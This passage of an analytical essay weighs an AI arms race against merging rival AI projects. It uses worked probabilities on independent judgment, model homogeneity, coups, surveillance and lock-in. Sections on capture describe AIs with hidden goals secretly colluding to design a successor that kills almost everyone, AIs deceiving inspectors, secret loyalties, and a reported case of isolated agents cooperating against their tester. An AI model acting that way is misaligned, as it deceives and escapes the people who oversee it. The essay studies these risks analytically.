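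They reply that every way of life gives up some goods for others, as devoted parents may give up some success at work. That is fair, and they claim only that a hivemind is one desirable possibility among many. A few small hiveminds in a world of individuals would probably add to its variety. But a merger has to include every serious competitor to end an AI race, and variety disappears at that scale.

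If only AIs merged, people could remain as varied as they are now. The merged AI might protect many ways of living, like the tolerant singleton that Bostrom described. If variety is valuable for its own sake, the loss could then be small, unless the separate AIs also had lives of value. The practical benefits of variety would be harder to keep, because even a tolerant AI would have no equal to point out its mistakes.

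Danaher and Petersen partly accept this practical argument. Their case for open-mindedness is close to Mill's. They want people to experiment with new ways of living because present values may be wrong. But an experiment needs a way to stop if it goes badly and something to compare the result with. If everybody joined a hivemind, there would be no other society to compare it with, as with Bostrom's bad singleton.

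### Variety as a way of finding mistakes

The practical value of separate agents can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose three judges must each decide whether an AI system is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently and the majority decides, the group is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

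If the three judges always give the same answer, the group is right only 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone. If they give the same answer in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, it is right 84.8% of the time.

When independent judges disagree, they also give a warning that the case is difficult and needs another look. They all agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right more than 98% of the time. Judges who always agree never give this warning, and their unanimous verdict is no more reliable than one judge's opinion.

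A merged mind might make up for this by being a better judge. It could combine evidence that the three had kept to themselves, as Danaher and Petersen's argument about problem-solving suggests. To match the independent majority, it would have to cut its error rate from 20% to 10.4%. That seems possible if the judges' main problem was missing information, but less likely if it was a bias that would distort how the merged mind read all the evidence. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, an independent majority is right just 35% of the time.

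The benefit also depends on who can act. Suppose the AI system is in fact dangerous, and each judge has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that somebody releases it depends on the rule:

| Who must approve the release | Three independent judges | Three judges who always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them | 48.8% | 20% |
| A majority | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 20% |

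An unregulated AI race follows the rule in the top row, because each developer can release its own system whatever the others think. Under that rule, independent judgment makes a disaster more likely, because one developer's mistake is enough to cause it. This is a strong argument for merging developers, and people who praise diversity in general terms tend to overlook it.

But the other rows show that if rivals keep their separate judgment and give up only the right to act on it alone, the risk falls well below that of a single merged judge. However, if each judge also has a 20% chance of rejecting a safe system, requiring all three to approve would block almost half of all safe systems, compared with 10.4% under majority rule. The right rule therefore depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a safe one.

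### Separate AIs that give similar answers

These calculations assume that separate agents make independent mistakes. Even unmerged AI models may share mistakes, because their developers use similar data and training methods. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a short product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

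For 79% of the requests, a single model's repeated answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river. The researchers warned that combining several models may not provide real diversity if the models were trained similarly.

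The sameness is probably less extreme than these scores suggest. The study's baseline, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers, came mostly from answers to different requests, and texts about the same thing are naturally more alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make the answers more varied. The models therefore do converge, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

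Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But human writers have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people would make it today. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than the people whose writing they learned from.

When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A prompt can evidently make models avoid the obvious answer, but that falls short of the independence the three judges need.

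Jiang and colleagues also tested AI systems that developers use to evaluate other AIs. They collected 25 human ratings for each of a set of answers and compared the averages with the systems' scores. The scores matched the human averages less well when people disagreed about an answer or when several answers were about equally good. If developers train new models to score well with these evaluators, the models may learn to satisfy a single standard of quality even where people have many.

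None of this shows that different models would miss the same danger. Models could all compare time to a river and still notice different faults in a safety plan, or write very different poems and miss the same fault. To test this directly, researchers could give several companies' models the same dangerous systems to assess and count how often the models missed the same ones. If this happened often, a race between separate companies would have the risks of many developers acting alone without much of the benefit of independent judgment. Adding another company's AI as a safety check would also achieve less than it seems to.

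## Capture and irreversibility: who controls the arrangement, and can it be undone

Separate AIs may often miss the same dangers, but while several developers each have a powerful AI, nobody can use one to rule everyone else without overcoming the others. An arrangement that joins the AIs removes that obstacle, so its members need to know who could take control of it and whether they could ever leave.

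One member might take control, as in the race table when A gets more than three-quarters of the weight in a merged AI's goal. The other members would be looking out for this, and at first they would probably still have the money, engineers and armed forces to resist. The managers, engineers and inspectors who run the arrangement might take control instead. The members could be slow to notice, because they would depend on these people to report problems. Or the AI might take control from all of them while they were watching one another.

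### How a few people could take over

Most coups need many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and enough refusals will stop the attempt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly make military or government AIs loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law. Somebody might build a secret loyalty into AIs that everyone else trusts, and those AIs could pass it on to the successors they help design. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

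A single international project with a ban on competitors, like the MAGIC proposal, would probably be harder to capture than a company's project, because engineers from several countries would check one another's work, making a secret loyalty harder to insert. But the project would have exclusive access by design, so whoever captured it would face no comparable AI outside and would probably be harder to resist.

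The danger also exists without any coupling. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives an estimated 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. A fair comparison has to count that risk against the race as well.

### When the AIs make the deal

The best-known account of capture by AI is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Scott Alexander, one of its writers, had earlier proposed an unchallengeable AI as the way to escape Moloch. In the scenario, American and Chinese AIs become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the leading AIs on both sides secretly have goals of their own.

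As war threatens, these AIs help arrange a peace deal. They jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, and both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only that successor. The governments think Consensus-1 will enforce the peace on behalf of both countries. But it pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and it later kills almost everyone.

In this scenario, AIs merge as Dai describes, but people are left out of the bargain. The merger would look successful for a while, because the race would be over and the treaty would be holding. People would have little chance of noticing the problem, because only the AIs that wrote the design would understand it well enough to check it. If Dai is right that merged AIs would not need laws among themselves, they would also have no reason of their own to keep the laws that protect people.

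This scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and it requires both AIs to have hidden goals. If each has an independent 20% chance of having them, both do only 4% of the time. Only one does another 32% of the time, and the honest AI might expose it. But if honest AIs can't detect the deception, a merger is unsafe whenever at least one AI has hidden goals, which is 36% of the time. Similar training would make it more likely that both have hidden goals. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had already cooperated against the company testing them.

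### Would the world have to watch everybody?

The more an arrangement has to prevent, the more power it needs, and the more valuable it becomes to anyone who wants to capture it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the main argument that this power might have to be very great. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

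Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization by default, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even one person in a million wanting to destroy a city would have been too many.

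Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. By this he means that states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, that nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and that people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

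He illustrates the remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income.

Bostrom, however, treats an AI race between a few states as a different kind of vulnerability from the one that leads him to consider surveillance of citizens. In such a race, a few powerful actors have reasons to do something destructive, and stopping them requires an authority that can hold states to an agreement. Domestic surveillance might not help and could even make conflict between states worse.

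Universal surveillance becomes relevant if small groups can build dangerous AI. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take one chip after four tenfold improvements in method. Treaty inspectors who began with large data centres might then have to inspect offices and homes.

Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system could be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Governments could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. As a safeguard, he suggests a system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each of them only the information it needs. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times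 might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic.

He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the costs, one of which is that a world government would be a single point of failure.

### Caplan's opposite fear

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the remedy could be worse than the danger. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the most brutal dictatorships of the twentieth century didn't last longer. He argues that Communist regimes reformed because new leaders, such as Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev, would not keep sacrificing as many lives and as much wealth. He rejects the usual answer that the systems were unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin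 and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania did, but it would then stagnate until stronger neighbours could remove it. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

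Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and he has few cases to go on. He treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. But the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether people have other countries to compare with their own.

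Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that he expects any world government to begin as a democracy, but he worries about what it might become once no free country remained outside it.

An AI arrangement could leave countries in place. If one project had a monopoly on powerful AI, people could still compare the governments of nearly 200 states, so some of the protection that Caplan values would survive. But states that disliked what the project had become might be unable to do anything about it.

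80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate all competition and resistance, and that no past regime has come close. That is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could do it from scratch. It is a weaker reason to doubt that someone could do it by capturing a worldwide AI arrangement, because the members would already have done much of the first step.

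Caplan doesn't expect ordinary surveillance to make such regimes last much longer, because they were already good at suppressing dissent. He thinks the threat to them is a secret sceptic who rises to the top, so he worries more about brain scans that could find sceptics, drugs that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Some advocates of joined minds hope to build a link that could read people's thoughts, and such a link would help a regime like this find secret sceptics.

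Capture might also bring back the danger the arrangement was supposed to prevent. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An engineer who found a fault in a captured AI project might well keep quiet.

### Why AI could make it permanent

Past tyrannies depended on people, who die, quarrel and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do any human job could end this dependence. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AI and let it defend itself, they think the institution could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years.

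The institution would have to preserve those goals exactly. It could store an entire artificial mind and ask it what to do in each new situation, instead of relying on a written constitution that later generations would reinterpret. Computers can correct copying errors, and keeping copies in many places would protect the stored mind from any local accident.

Its AIs would also have to stay loyal while they learned about a changing world. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI or have many copies vote. Suppose seven copies vote, and each has an independent 5% chance of having drifted from the original goal. Drifted copies would be in the majority in only about one vote in 5,000. But voting would protect the goal from improvements as well as errors, and it would not help if all the copies drifted in the same direction.

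Finally, the institution would need to have no serious rival. Its AIs could far outnumber everyone else, and it would need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or escaping into space.

Caplan quotes George Orwell's *1984* on the four ways a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, a revolt of the masses, a strong and discontented middle group, or loss of its own will to rule. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would have no foreign enemy on Earth. Its AIs would put down revolts and do the middle group's work, and they would not lose the will to carry on.

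Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend. They point out that if developers kept building more capable AIs without solving this problem, AIs with unintended goals could end up ruling permanently.

Permanence could also protect something good, such as a ban on certain weapons or a rule that future decisions must be democratic. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for an institution that only the decisions of particular people can change. Members of an AI arrangement could try to make their right to end it the part that nobody could remove.

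### A race compared with a shared arrangement

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a race carries a 2% risk of disaster each year. Coupling reduces this to 0.2% a year but adds a one-time 20% risk that somebody permanently captures the arrangement. If disaster and capture both count as failure, the chance of a good outcome after *t* years is 0.98ᵗ for the race and 0.8 × 0.998ᵗ for coupling.

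| How long the race would last | Good outcome if the rivals race | Good outcome if they couple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 78% |
| 20 years | 67% | 77% |
| 50 years | 36% | 72% |

The risks of racing and of capture are equal after a little more than 12 years. Risking capture isn't worth it if the race will end soon anyway, perhaps because researchers are close to making AI safe, but racing is much worse if it lasts for decades.

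A short race can still be very dangerous. With a 10% risk in each of three years, the chance of a good outcome would be 73%, compared with about 80% for coupling. People who expect powerful AI soon and think the next few years are unusually risky may therefore have as much reason to couple as people who expect a long race.

The comparison depends on how bad capture would be. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If a good outcome is worth 1, a disaster 0 and capture −1, the race would have to last about 29 years before coupling became the better choice. If capture were mild, with one country only getting more than its share, coupling would become the better choice after a shorter race.

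Whether coupling is better than racing also depends on whether the risk of capture comes only at the start. Caplan's account of succession suggests that each change of leadership could bring a new risk. Even with no risk at the start, an annual risk of capture above about 1.8% would make coupling worse than racing, however long the race lasted.

### Can the members get out?

The Cato Institute warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". A right to leave would give member states a similar option, but the euro and Brexit show that leaving is hard without a working substitute. For an AI project, the substitute might be national chips, engineers and a recent copy of the shared model. These would also help a member cheat.

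An easy exit therefore weakens the commitment. Suppose it cuts the risk of permanent capture from 20% to 10%, but raises the yearly risk of disaster from 0.2% to 1% because members keep their own projects ready and sometimes leave. The chance of a good outcome is then 81% over 10 years and 54% over 50, compared with 78% and 72% without the exit. With these numbers, an easy exit is worth having if the race would last less than about 15 years.

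Exit rights can help one member take control. The member with the best AI of its own would lose least by leaving, so it could threaten to leave unless the others gave it more influence. A long notice period, with inspectors staying until the end, would give the others time to respond, but it would also delay members trying to escape a captured arrangement.

An expiry date, like the Coal and Steel Community's, lets an arrangement end without any member taking the hostile step of leaving. But members know the date in advance, and as it approaches, they have less future cooperation to lose and more reason to prepare for a race. They could instead vote every year to extend the arrangement to ten years from the date of the vote. The end would then stay distant as long as they were satisfied, although if a vote failed, the arrangement would still have nine years to run.

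An AI that had taken control would not switch itself off when a treaty lapsed. The expiry would have to be enforced physically, for example with chips that stop working unless the members issue a new permit each month. This would fail if the AI could forge the permits or get other chips.

Dividing control among several key-holders would make it harder for any one party to take over. Suppose an AI project's most dangerous abilities need the consent of three out of five key-holders, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the chance that three or more are corrupt is less than 1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that something compromises all five at once, such as a coup or a very persuasive AI, the total risk is almost 6%. Bostrom gives an example of such a shared failure in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*: at one point during the August 1991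 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Rival inspectors are probably the best protection against the people who run the arrangement. Inspectors from competing states have a reason to expose one another's cheating, as Argentina's and Brazil's do. They would be less useful against an AI that understood its own design better than they did. To check it, they might need advanced AIs that other people had built in other ways. A complete merger would leave none, so even a close arrangement has a practical reason to keep some AIs separate. Those AIs would have to be capable enough to find faults in the central one but too weak to restart the race, and nobody knows whether an AI can be both.

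These safeguards would do little against an AI that could deceive all the members. They would protect better against people, and they would be most useful early on, while members could still shut the system down by force.

### A race can also end for good

Advocates of coupling can reply that refusing to join could also lead to outcomes that can't be undone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A state that avoided war might still lose control of an AI capable of defeating the world's armies. And if it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have so much power at home that democracy would probably not survive.

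*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state that won the race could place itself above all others, and that an AI that escaped control could do the same. Either could create a singleton, a single decision-maker with control over the world, whose goals nobody else had negotiated.

The 2% yearly risk in the example covered only disasters. If there were also a one-time chance of just over 4% that the winner of the race would take permanent control, coupling would be the better choice even over ten years.

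The reply depends on the winner keeping its lead. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the first country to achieve an AI breakthrough could hold on to it long enough to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues mention other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, the race is less likely to end in permanent rule by one state, though an AI that nobody controlled could still do irreversible harm.

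Katzke and Futerman don't conclude that states should merge their projects. Their model is another case of what Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each state races only because it fears the other, so reliable verification would be enough to stop them. They think verification is achievable because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That may be too optimistic, since research by AI agents can look much like ordinary commercial use. But if verification works, states could end the race and still keep their own AIs, which they would need if they ever had to leave the agreement.
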